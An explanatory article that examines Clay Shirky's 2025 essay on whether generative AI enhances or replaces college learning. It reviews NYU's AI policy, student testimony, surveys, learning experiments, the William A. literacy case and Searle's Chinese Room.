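# Clay Shirky's 2025 essay "Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?"

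## The essay's argument and the NYU conversations behind it

*Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?* is an essay by Clay Shirky, an administrator at New York University (NYU), about how generative AI affects learning in college. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes text or code in response to requests in ordinary language. The Chronicle of Higher Education, a US newspaper on university affairs, published the essay on April 29, 2025. Shirky argues that many students use AI to skip the effort that would have helped them learn, and that universities were wrong to hope that good uses of AI would crowd out the bad ones.

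Shirky made his name writing about the social effects of the internet, in books such as *Here Comes Everybody* and *Cognitive Surplus*, and did not come to the subject as an opponent of classroom technology. In *Napster, Udacity, and the Academy* (2012), he compared the arrival of the massive open online course, or MOOC, which anyone can follow over the internet, with that of the MP3 file in the music business. He expected universities to handle the shock about as badly as the record companies had. Holbo (2013), in *Shirky, Udacity and the University*, summed up the thesis as unbundling, meaning that people would no longer have to buy a four-year package to get some learning. Even then, Shirky thought that what MOOCs offered "isn't replacement", a line quoted in *If Udacity is Napster, Who Will Be iTunes?* (2012). The title of his 2025 essay returns to the idea of replacement. He did not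 welcome every device, though, and in 2014 he banned laptops, tablets and phones from his own classes.

Shirky (2026), in *Students Are Skipping the Hardest Part of Growing Up*, says he has helped NYU's teachers and students adapt to digital tools since 2015. He is now vice provost for AI and technology in education, and his work on AI is mostly advising. In October 2024, a student columnist in Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, complained that the university had no coherent AI policy. Shirky replied in the comments that it would never have a uniform one. Computer science instructors had told his office that graduates would need AI at work, so students had to practice with it. Screenwriting instructors had said that the union their students hoped to join forbade AI by contract. He thought an administrator could write little that would cover both cases.

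The Provost's Office gave general guidance in *Teaching with Generative Tools*. It recommended that students acknowledge any AI use, take responsibility for the accuracy of what they submit, and understand that they learn only from productive effort. It told instructors to explain their rules in the syllabus, discuss the reasons in class, and talk about what the work would teach as well as the penalties for cheating. If a student admitted to misusing AI, the office suggested that instructors could have the student redo the work and show evidence of editing. The office would not license or endorse detection software, citing high error rates, especially for students whose first language is not English. In the 2025 essay, Shirky summarizes the approach as stressing the connection between effort and learning and offering a second chance before marking down. This approach relies on persuasion,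 so it works only if students who hear good reasons mostly act on them.

### Output and experience

Shirky begins by distinguishing a course's output, which is papers, exams and projects, from its real product, which is the student's experience of putting effort and thought into the work. He says the paper itself has "the shelf life of sour cream" and an economic value of about zero. He calls it a MacGuffin, the film term for an object that everyone in the plot chases but whose nature hardly matters. In *I, chatbot*, a later article for the Yale alumni magazine, he makes the same point by comparing a history class to a tire factory. Factory workers put in effort to make tires, but history students write papers so that they will put in the effort, because the class is meant to produce historians.

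Shirky cites Herbert Simon, the Nobel laureate who helped found cognitive science, for the link between effort and learning, but the quotation he gives is slightly inaccurate. Simon's remark appears in *How Learning Works* (2010), a handbook that DiPietro and Lovett wrote with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university. Shirky writes that learning comes "only as a result of what the student does and thinks", where the handbook has "only from what the student does and thinks". That difference doesn't change the meaning. But Shirky also quotes Simon as concluding that a teacher can advance learning "only by influencing the student to learn", where the handbook has "only by influencing what the student does to learn".

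That difference is small and it matters. Shirky's version makes teaching sound like persuasion. The handbook's version covers persuasion along with everything else that shapes how students spend their time, including the choice of task and the conditions under which they do it. Simon's own lecture, *What We Know About Learning* (1997), fits the broader reading: learning takes place in students' minds "and nowhere else", and the design of teaching starts with "dreaming up experiences for students". (Simon was apparently paraphrasing an older Carnegie Mellon figure, Elliott Dunlap Smith, so the words may not be his to begin with.)

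Teachers cannot see a student's experience directly, so they grade the output and infer the experience from it. Shirky explains that this was reasonable because students had to understand a subject and organize some thoughts to write about it, so a grade for the writing was roughly a grade for the understanding. He grants that this logic was "never ironclad", since students with money could always buy an essay. His office's guidance had already compared AI to those paid services, except that AI was free and open to everyone. Since late 2022, it has been cheaper and easier for students to produce a paper without having the experience, and teachers learn much less than before from a competent paper about what the student understood. Without reliable detectors, they cannot solve this problem by reading more closely.

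The distinction between output and experience works best for an essay on Hamlet, one of Shirky's examples. It is less clear when making the product is the skill being taught. If a programming course teaches students to build software with AI, as some NYU instructors wanted, then prompting a model is part of the experience and the working program matters too. Shirky concedes that for many tasks automation matters more than the user's comprehension, but he thinks that for student work, a tool that improves the output and degrades the experience is a bad trade.

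### Two problems instead of one spectrum

AI can also help students learn. They can ask it to explain a difficult concept, write practice quizzes, or comment on the diction of a draft. They can also have it summarize their own paper to check whether the meaning came through. Shirky calls these engaged uses. Lazy use, or substitution, means having AI do the work that the assignment is meant to make the student do. Students began using AI in both ways as soon as ChatGPT appeared.

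NYU's strategy was to promote engaged use and let it displace lazy use. Shirky described the assumption most bluntly in an August 2025 New York Times piece, which Levere excerpts in *LEVR's thoughts NY Times article*: telling students that they could use ChatGPT for practice tests or feedback "would persuade students to forgo the lazy uses. It did not." In the April essay, he attributes this mistake to picturing lazy and engaged use, as he and many colleagues had, as two ends of one spectrum, where moving toward one meant moving away from the other. He now thinks they are independent options.

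Suppose a sophomore has a history essay and a philosophy essay due in the same week. For history, she writes a draft, asks ChatGPT where the argument is hard to follow, and rewrites two paragraphs. For philosophy, she pastes in the prompt and hands in ChatGPT's answer. If students' AI use falls on a spectrum, she is somewhere in the middle, and a good workshop on AI feedback should lead her to treat all her assignments more like the history essay. In Shirky's view, the workshop may improve her history essay further while ChatGPT still writes her philosophy essay. This could happen even if she understood the workshop perfectly, because it taught her how to get good comments on a draft and she had no draft the night before the philosophy deadline.

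"Independent" is probably too strong a word for what Shirky has found. If the two habits were independent, knowing how much a student uses AI for feedback would not help predict how much the same student uses it for substitution, and nobody could establish that without data on both habits in the same people. Within a single assignment the two do compete to some extent, since a student who had AI write everything has nothing of their own to get feedback on. Shirky's wording is better when he says that faculty and students have been telling him the spectrum view is untrue, "or at least not true enough." This weaker claim is enough to support the practical conclusion. If engaged use does not reliably displace lazy use, universities need to discourage lazy use as well as encourage engaged use.

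Shirky thinks discouraging lazy use is the harder of the two, because ignorance doesn't cause it. It is easy to explain that giving an assignment to ChatGPT does as much for the mind as moving a barbell with a forklift does for the muscles. Students have consistently said they understand that some uses harm them. They carry on for the same reason they might skip a workout, because people are very good at justifying behavior that is pleasant but unhelpful. If that is right, a policy built on explanation gives students information they already have. Shirky also cites experiments on AI and learning, a Tennessee court case, and comparisons with the calculator and with a philosopher's thought experiment.

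The essay ends with Shirky's worry and offers no remedy. He proposed a return to in-class and oral assessment only in August, as Fortune (2025) reported. His diagnosis has outlasted the strategy it replaced. In March 2026, RNZ's *Using AI to avoid hard conversations* (2026) introduced him to New Zealand radio listeners with the same two problems.

### What teachers and students told him

Shirky's evidence comes mainly from two years of conversations at NYU. In fifteen minutes, one professor told him that he had "AI-proofed" his assignments, rewording standard problems so that the AI of the day would fail to answer them. His students complained that the work was too hard. When he told them that the assignments were the usual ones, they said he was interfering with their "learning styles". The professor also described a student who asked for an extension because ChatGPT had been down on the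 due date. Another, asked about largely AI-written work, said, "Everyone is doing it." A third said of a problem set that the professor wanted him to get from point A to point B, so "why wouldn't I use a car to get there?"

The car remark is the most useful of these because it states the opposing view clearly. Shirky argues that the purpose of an assignment is the work students do to complete it. If the purpose were only the finished product, the student would be right, and doing that work without AI would be silly.

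Other teachers had followed the office's recommendations and reported, with what Shirky calls real distress, that the advice was not working as well as everyone had hoped. He had heard teachers sound annoyed, curious, angry and excited before, but toward the end of 2024 he began, for the first time, to hear sadness often. *Students Hate Them. Universities Need Them* (Shirky, 2025) also describes a meeting that autumn at NYU's Abu Dhabi campus, where a philosophy professor told him that he had tried talking to students about how AI could interfere with their learning, and that it had failed.

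Students were unhappy too. One of Shirky's colleagues had collected remarks from students she described as "deeply conflicted", who had started using AI as a study aid and kept using it, justifying it but feeling uneasy. One had become lazier and felt that AI "slowly causes my brain to lose the ability to think critically". Another said that it had taken creativity away. A third used summaries when a text was confusing, long or dull, and a fourth feared that people would someday read only summaries. Three of these four remarks are about reading, which is a little awkward for an argument built around written assignments. It may also make things worse for teachers, who have nothing to inspect when a student reads a summary instead of the text.

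The bleakest testimony is a November 2024 post on NYU's Reddit forum, titled "Can't stop using Chat GPT on HW". The writer claimed to be a senior, and Shirky found the account's history consistent with an NYU undergraduate's. "I know I am learning NOTHING, but I am too far behind now" to manage without it, the student wrote, and expected to graduate having retained nothing from the major. The post describes something closer to a trap than to idleness, because each assignment that AI completes leaves the student less able to do the next one alone.

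Shirky attributes much of students' adoption of AI to anxiety about grades, the transcripts employers will see, and the time taken up by jobs, internships and extracurricular activities. It is hard to give students a tool that can save them ten hours without hurting their average and then tell them not to use it that way. In *I, chatbot* he goes further and says that early research gives more reason to worry about anxiety than about laziness, especially since chatbots provide unearned reassurance along with the text. His word "lazy" therefore describes a way of using AI better than it describes the students who use it that way.

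These stories show that such cases exist and how the people involved explain them. They also count against the strongest version of the old strategy, since some teachers did what the office recommended and still saw plenty of substitution. But no one compared those classes with similar ones that had gone without the advice, so it may have helped somewhat even if the results were disappointing. Teachers with a problem are also more likely to seek out the vice provost, and a colleague who gathers remarks from conflicted students will hear few from contented ones. Other NYU students sounded more cheerful at a university symposium in October 2024. According to NYU's *Recap of Teaching and Learning with Generative AI*, they asked for more guidance from faculty, argued that outright bans were no solution, and presented their own uses of AI in research, writing and project management.

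Testimony also can't establish how much learning was lost. The Reddit writer's "NOTHING" is a judgment made in distress, and Shirky argues elsewhere in the essay that students judge their own learning poorly. He has overestimates in mind, but the same caution applies to a despairing student, who may underestimate.

### Counting use and opinion

In *I, chatbot*, Shirky cites a Digital Education Council survey covering 16 countries, in which five out of six students were using AI in their coursework. This shows that AI use is widespread, but it doesn't support the argument about lazy use, because a student who generates a practice quiz and a student who submits a generated essay both count as users.

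Teachers' opinions of AI have soured. In 2026, the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson* surveyed more than 460 professors in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact* (Whitford, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of them said AI had affected their courses somewhat or very negatively, up from 42 percent a year earlier. Nearly nine in ten had received work that they knew or believed came from AI, yet only 64 percent felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell the difference. That gap illustrates Shirky's point about grading. In the *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026), which Elon University describes as non-scientific, 95 percent of the college faculty surveyed feared student overreliance on AI, and 62 percent expected AI to worsen learning outcomes over the next five years.

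Dartmouth (2026) more or less tested the student's claim that "Everyone is doing it." Between June and September 2026, its researchers surveyed over 1,500 Dartmouth students and another 1,000 at colleges around the country. Eleven percent reported using AI to solve problem sets, while 49 percent thought their peers did. Eight percent admitted to copying and pasting AI text with little editing, and they put the figure for their peers at 50 percent. Both sets of numbers are suspect, because people underreport what they are ashamed of and hear more about other people's shortcuts than about their ordinary work. The true figures presumably fall somewhere in the wide range between the two. The belief affects students whether or not it is accurate, since 39 percent felt pressured to use AI because their peers did. In the national sample, 84 percent said that using AI for writing can hurt the development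 of writing skills, which supports Shirky's claim that students already know this.

The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) also examined roughly 130,000 course evaluations from fall 2023 to spring 2026 and found that students were spending more time on coursework, with the sharpest increases in fields that had once required the least. This seems to count against the idea that AI was simply doing students' homework, since hours should then have fallen. But professors were restricting AI and in-class devices over the same period, so the rise could equally mean that the restrictions worked. Students also reported their hours from memory.

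These figures all describe use, opinion or time, not learning. Measuring learning would require testing what students can do without the AI.

Shirky himself has also given a reason to distrust what students tell a university about AI. In October 2025 he told Washington Square News that the main thing his office had learned from student feedback was "that students don't trust us." The office had asked students to disclose their AI use to their teachers, and they were only moderately willing. Even when the university promised in advance that they would not get in trouble if a teacher disliked what they disclosed, they did not believe it. They also knew that they learned less when they took shortcuts, but felt pressure to take them from limited time, outside commitments and grades.

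Asked what concerned him most, Shirky said that the biggest issue was "not cheating, it's learning loss." One occurs without the other more often than the usual arguments about AI in college suggest. A student who reads AI summaries all semester, with the instructor's permission, breaks no rule and may learn little. Universities are better equipped to deal with cheating than with learning loss, which Shirky considers part of the problem. Instructors both assign and grade the work, so they act as coaches and referees, and the more students see them as referees, the harder it is to talk about learning. NYU's second chance for AI-written work has the same weakness, because students must admit what they did to the person who grades them before that person can help.

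## What experiments show about AI that helps and AI that substitutes

To find out what students learned while practicing with AI, researchers have to test them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It is the first AI experiment that Shirky cites. The students practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group used GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but followed guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only their textbook and notes.

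During practice, students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. On a test without AI, the GPT Base group did 17 percent worse than the control group. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work. These percentages are relative to the control group's score, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks out of 100 on the test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

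The trial supports Shirky's point about grading. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the GPT Base students were well ahead of the control group, when they were behind.

Shirky reports only the result for GPT Base. He cites the paper under its earlier title, "Generative AI Can Harm Learning". Bastani and colleagues published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 with "Without Guardrails" added to the title. The new title is fairer, because GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, though it didn't produce a lasting gain. Students who used GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice as students with a textbook, but about the same on the test.

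GPT Tutor also worked without anyone having to persuade students to restrain themselves, because it withheld answers. A university could provide a similar tutor, but students who got tired of hints could open ChatGPT in another tab.

### Solutions and explanations

Shirky also mentions an unnamed study in which students with access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) overestimated how much they had learned. His wording almost exactly matches a sentence in *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024). He leaves out the paper's main experimental result, that access to AI made no significant difference to how much students learned overall.

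Two laboratory experiments at a German university involved 107 and 69 students, most of whom had never programmed in Python. Each student took a test, spent 45 minutes on short lessons with practice questions, and then took a similar test, earning one euro for each correct answer. About half could use ChatGPT during the lessons. In the first experiment, students with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 questions on average and the others by 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

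The laboratory's computers had blocked copying and pasting in that first experiment, which the researchers hadn't intended. Three weeks later they ran it again with copying enabled. Students sent ChatGPT 7.7 messages on average, up from 4.5. After adjusting for differences between the students, the researchers found that each student made about three more requests for solutions, while requests for explanations hardly changed. Students made 42 percent of their requests for solutions before trying the question.

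Copying let students get through 1.7 more practice questions. But among students who had covered the same amount of material, those who could copy answered 1.4 fewer questions correctly on the final test. They covered more material but understood each topic less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Asking for explanations was associated with better understanding, but not with a higher overall score. These comparisons were exploratory, and students chose what to ask, so those who sought explanations may have been more interested to begin with.

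The copying result is the closest these studies come to evidence for Shirky's claim that engaged and lazy use are independent. When lazy use became easier, students did more of it, and engaged use didn't change. But NYU had hoped that more engaged use would lead to less lazy use, and Lehmann and colleagues didn't try to increase engaged use, so they didn't test this. Their result does suggest that a small nuisance, such as having to retype a question, can reduce lazy use without reducing engaged use.

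They also studied 113 graduate students in two programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each submitted answer resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from other differences, they used its outages, which cut off some students at times unrelated to their ability. Handing in an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grades on later questions by an estimated 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate depends on resemblance being a good sign of use, but unlike the laboratory experiments, it comes from weeks of real coursework.

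AI may harm weaker students most. In the laboratory, students who began with more knowledge benefited more from access to ChatGPT, while those who began with less understood the material less well than comparable students without access.

### The feeling of learning

The overestimate that Shirky mentions was fairly small. Students with ChatGPT rated their learning about a third of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than would be predicted from their test results. Still, the overestimate fits the older idea of "desirable difficulties", education researchers' term for effort that feels like struggle but improves lasting learning, such as recalling a fact from memory instead of rereading it. Shirky takes the term from a video by the documentarian Joss Fong, who warns that people tend to read a little struggle as a sign that they aren't learning.

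The best evidence he gives for this is a study of physics teaching that didn't involve AI. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), by Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and colleagues, compared introductory physics classes at Harvard in which students worked actively on the material with classes in which they listened to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. The content and handouts were identical. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment the following semester. A chatbot's fluent explanation might also mislead students about how much they have learned, as a polished lecture can, but this experiment didn't test that.

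In an article for TheScienceBreaker, Deslauriers and McCarty advised teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. NYU was already recommending something similar.

The Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft study that Shirky cites relies on self-reports, so it is also weaker evidence if people misjudge their own thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically about 59 percent of them. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident in themselves. Shirky summarizes the finding about confidence in AI correctly. But the survey adds little to the case that AI harms students, because it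 did not test learning and because thinking less critically may be sensible when AI is reliable at the task.

### Experiments since the essay

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reported a trial with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. After completing two tasks with the library, everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower, a bigger loss than the 17 percent in the Turkish trial. On average, the AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

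Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four participants handed all the coding to it and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Seven asked it only conceptual questions, fixed their own errors, and averaged 65 percent. Two had it write the code, asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86 percent. The averages are unreliable because the groups are so small, and the participants chose their own methods. Still, the last two participants complicate Shirky's categories, because their first request would have looked like lazy use.

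The AI group also reported learning less than the others, and they were right. So people using AI don't always misjudge how much they are learning.

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran much larger experiments in April with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions. They also counted skipped questions as a measure of giving up.

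| Final questions | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter by asking the AI. In the second, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

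In that second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final questions, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89 percent, while the control group, who had no assistant, solved 77 percent. AI can't explain the difference between these last two groups, since both worked without it. The more capable or determined people probably chose to ignore the assistant, so the lower score among those who took answers may also be partly due to who they were rather than how they used AI.

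It's also unclear how much these experiments show about learning. The sessions lasted about 10 to 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and participants were paid regardless of how well they did. Adults don't forget how to do fractions that quickly. More likely, the control group had warmed up on a dozen problems, while the AI users had gotten used to not working and suddenly had to start. That would still matter to a student facing the next problem set, but it isn't the lasting loss that the student on Reddit feared.

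### Evidence over weeks and years

In a November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 with strong causal evidence, 42 of which concerned AI tools for students. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use consistently improves learning.

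In one trial in the review, Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it and the others 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT users understood the concepts less well. Because the groups' study times differed, the trial can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of studying less. This hardly matters for Shirky's argument, since saving time is a large part of why students use AI.

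Small trials may not reflect what happens when millions of students use AI unsupervised. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that researchers can measure learning in controlled studies, while records of everyday AI use cover far more people but don't show what they learned. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem by analyzing 3.2 million interactions by US students, from fifth grade through college, on the online mathematics platform ALEKS. They compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph-based problems, which are harder to enter.

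After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising them. On supervised tests, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise have gotten 80 percent right would get 75 percent. The researchers couldn't see whether any particular student had used AI, but a general decline in mathematics, from the pandemic for example, should have affected both kinds of problem, so ChatGPT is the most likely explanation.

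### Trials in which AI helped

Several trials in the Stanford review found that students learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 US undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, using either AI or traditional resources. The AI group scored higher on knowledge tests taken without AI, both immediately and a week later. Their unaided writing was clearer and more relevant, though no better in overall quality. Students who had used AI for explanations kept more of the benefit than those who had used it to draft the essay.

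Anand and Idan (2026) likewise found that ChatGPT improved the knowledge scores of US undergraduates, mostly engineers, who studied machine learning for three days. Students who were better at prompting it and checking its output gained more. Students in both trials used general-purpose chatbots with no guardrails, which is evidence against generalizing the Turkish result to all uses of ordinary ChatGPT. The tasks may explain some of the difference in results. Students learning a new subject can use a chatbot in place of a textbook, while students given practice problems can use it to avoid practicing.

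The results from schools are mixed. In a trial that Google's LearnLM team helped run in Sierra Leone, 1,423 seventh and eighth graders worked in pairs with Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, following objectives set by their teachers. Their scores rose about a quarter of a standard deviation more than those of students who had standard lessons, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) gave 58 US high school students a neuroscience lesson, either in a digital textbook or in an AI version with quizzes and feedback, and the AI group did better immediately and three to seven days later. But when Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for nearly 7,000 US middle school students, the students practiced more slowly, completed fewer questions, and did no better overall on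 a later assessment.

Students can also learn from AI-written help without conversing with the AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics trial with 274 participants. Those who saw help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 percent, compared with under 2 percent for those who had no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help.

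Giving students the answer can help them learn more than giving them hints first. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US college students feedback on practice tasks, and those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who had to work through encouragement and hints first. The timing of the answer seems to matter, because students can learn from seeing it after they attempt a question but may never make the attempt if they see it beforehand.

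### Whether teaching good use reduces bad use

Most of these studies test Shirky's claim that lazy use harms learning, and on the whole they support it. The evidence is strongest for practice that students could have AI do for them, and weaker for essays, Shirky's main concern. Several studies also support his concession that engaged use can help. His criticism of NYU's strategy is a separate claim about whether students who learn good uses of AI give up the bad ones.

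None of the studies that Walker and colleagues describe tested this. Anand and Idan gave some novices a conceptual roadmap to guide their study with ChatGPT. It helped somewhat, but they measured knowledge of machine learning, not how often students took shortcuts. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) added prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot for 241 German students in grades seven to nine. The prompts didn't significantly change the students' use of those strategies, their effort, or their knowledge. A proper test would randomly assign some course sections to training in engaged use, then compare how much of their graded work the students in each section had AI do. The researchers would need a way to observe students doing that work, since students have reasons not to report having AI do it.

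Lehmann and colleagues doubted that students would follow voluntary guidelines, because people find it hard to put effort into learning now for a benefit later. Shen and Tamkin had a similar problem while preparing their trial. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, with stricter warnings, about 25 percent did. These participants were paid online workers, who had less reason than students to care about learning the material. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, and found no one in the control group using AI.

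## The William A. court case, the Chinese Room and the calculator

Shirky's most alarming example covers eight years of schooling, whereas most experiments on AI and learning last minutes or weeks. William A., as the courts called him, was a dyslexic student in the Clarksville-Montgomery County School System in Tennessee. He graduated in 2024 unable to read, with an average of 3.4 out of 4, about a B+.

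Shirky writes that William produced his papers by dictating a topic into speech-to-text software and pasting the words into an AI program such as ChatGPT. He then pasted the resulting paper into his own document and ran it through Grammarly, which corrects grammar and style. "That is how a kid can get through high school" with such an average, Shirky writes. According to Shirky, a local court ordered the school system to provide hundreds of hours of tutoring. The school system lost its appeal, in which it argued that William's ability to follow instructions and produce the requested output was an acceptable substitute for literacy.

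Shirky describes the steps correctly, taking them directly from the appeals court's opinion. But his account makes AI seem more important to the case than it was.

### What the judges decided

Federal law entitles children with disabilities to a "free appropriate public education". Teachers, administrators and parents draw up an individualized education plan (IEP) for each child and review it at least once a year. William's parents complained in March 2023, when he was in eleventh grade, that the school system had denied him that education. Phillip Hilliard, a state administrative judge, heard ten witnesses over three days in June and agreed with the parents. In the Tennessee Department of State's *Final Order* (2023), dated July 28, he awarded William 888 hours of tutoring. A dyslexia specialist, Sara McAfee, had estimated that William needed an hour every school day for three to four years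 to become a functional reader.

The parents sued in federal district court that August, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, because they wanted McAfee herself to do the tutoring. The school system countersued to overturn the award. In May 2024 Judge Aleta Trauger upheld the 888 hours but refused to require McAfee to provide them. The school system appealed, and three appeals judges ruled against it on February 3, 2025. Kethledge wrote the opinion in *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025).

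The school system lost because William's IEPs had the wrong goals. His first, for 2016–17, included two goals for basic reading skills, such as sounding out vowels and consonants. The later plans left these out and set targets for fluency instead, measured in words per minute. In January 2020 William read 59 words a minute, when the average for his grade was 151, and his new plan set a goal of 100, to be reached by using "decoding strategies" that he didn't have. An expert witness compared this to building a house without a foundation, and the school system did not rebut her. Some teachers at his high school already knew the reading program he needed.

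The school system argued in its defense that William had learned in ordinary classrooms, kept his average above 3.0 and moved up a grade each year. Kethledge answered that the Supreme Court had never treated promotion from grade to grade as proof of an appropriate education. Shirky paraphrases the defense as a claim that following instructions can replace literacy, but nothing in the defense resembles that. His paraphrase makes the school system sound as if it had taken a side in the philosophical argument he draws on.

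Shirky also says the schools failed William by looking at whether he completed assignments instead of whether he learned from them. Kethledge did write that the point of the law is "not simply to complete assignments", but he added that the law doesn't guarantee any particular outcome, including learning to read. It required the schools to give William a plan aimed at the obstacles that kept him from reading, and they never did.

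### What ChatGPT could have hidden

On January 29, 2020, William's special education teacher emailed a school psychologist: "This kid can't read." In November 2022, another teacher told William's mother that he couldn't read, and she asked for an independent evaluation. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so his teachers and mother knew about the problem before he could have used ChatGPT to hide it.

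William's grades were already misleading. In the spring of 2021, when he was in ninth grade, he failed all three of his English tests, with scores of 55, 43.5 and 25, and finished the semester with an A. He averaged 95.5 on homework, classwork and projects, and his teacher let students redo some assignments as often as they liked. He also took a separate English class for special education students, where he scored 100 on 41 of 43 assignments, and those grades counted toward his overall average.

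In eleventh grade, the year ChatGPT appeared, William averaged 59 on his English tests and got a C for the course. Clarksville Now, a local news site, reported that he could have failed without the work he did at home, where he used ChatGPT and Grammarly. So AI probably raised his grades toward the end. But his grade point average was already 3.4 when Hilliard ruled in July 2023, before William's senior year, and was still 3.4 when he graduated.

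William's plans allowed some software, including a program that read text aloud, but nobody at the school prescribed ChatGPT. The accommodation that made the AI papers possible was 24 extra hours for each assignment, which let him finish the work at home with whatever tools he could find. *Teaching and Shielding*, a summary of AI in Tennessee schools by the law firm Butler Snow, goes further than Shirky and describes the ruling as about a district that used AI in place of reading instruction. Perry Zirkel, who writes a legal column for NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal*, evidently reads the case differently, since in June 2026 he described a Utah decision from May as reflecting the "initial appearance of AI" in special education litigation.

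The opinion contains a passage that supports Shirky, though he doesn't quote it. Kethledge contrasted William's reading with his mathematics, where the extra support had let him study the same material as his classmates. In reading, he wrote, the workarounds "simply did the work for him." This is very close to Shirky's distinction between engaged and lazy use. It also shows that the same software can help a student learn in one subject and replace the learning in another. One of William's plans gave him the read-aloud program specifically for mathematics. He still has to do the algebra if the program reads him the problem, but he loses practice in reading if it reads him a passage meant to provide that practice.

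Shirky's image of moving a barbell with a forklift fits that second case well, since doing the work was the whole point, but it fits William's papers less well. A student who can do the work unaided improves by doing so, but William could not have written an essay on George Washington that way, and a ban on ChatGPT wouldn't have taught him the alphabet. He needed much easier work and someone to teach him. After about 35 sessions with McAfee, he had reached the second of the program's twelve steps, which covers material for pre-kindergarten to first grade. Some college students may have a milder version of his problem, like the NYU senior on Reddit who felt too far behind to stop using AI.

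"Lazy" is also the wrong word for William. Every teacher who testified called him exceptionally hardworking, and Hilliard saw his elaborate routine with the software as a sign of both his drive and his inability to read and write.

### The student in the Chinese Room

Shirky calls William's routine a practical version of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for choosing which characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are giving him a story and asking questions about it. The rules are so good that his replies look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word.

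Searle's argument was about computers. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though that wasn't in the story. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that a computer running the right program literally understands. In the room, Searle does by hand what the computer does, but he understands nothing. He concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

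Shirky replaces the man in the room with a student, and the rules with ChatGPT. He worries that colleges are letting students build "custom Chinese Rooms for themselves, one assignment at a time." In his version, the conclusion is about what the student fails to learn and no longer depends on what the machine understands.

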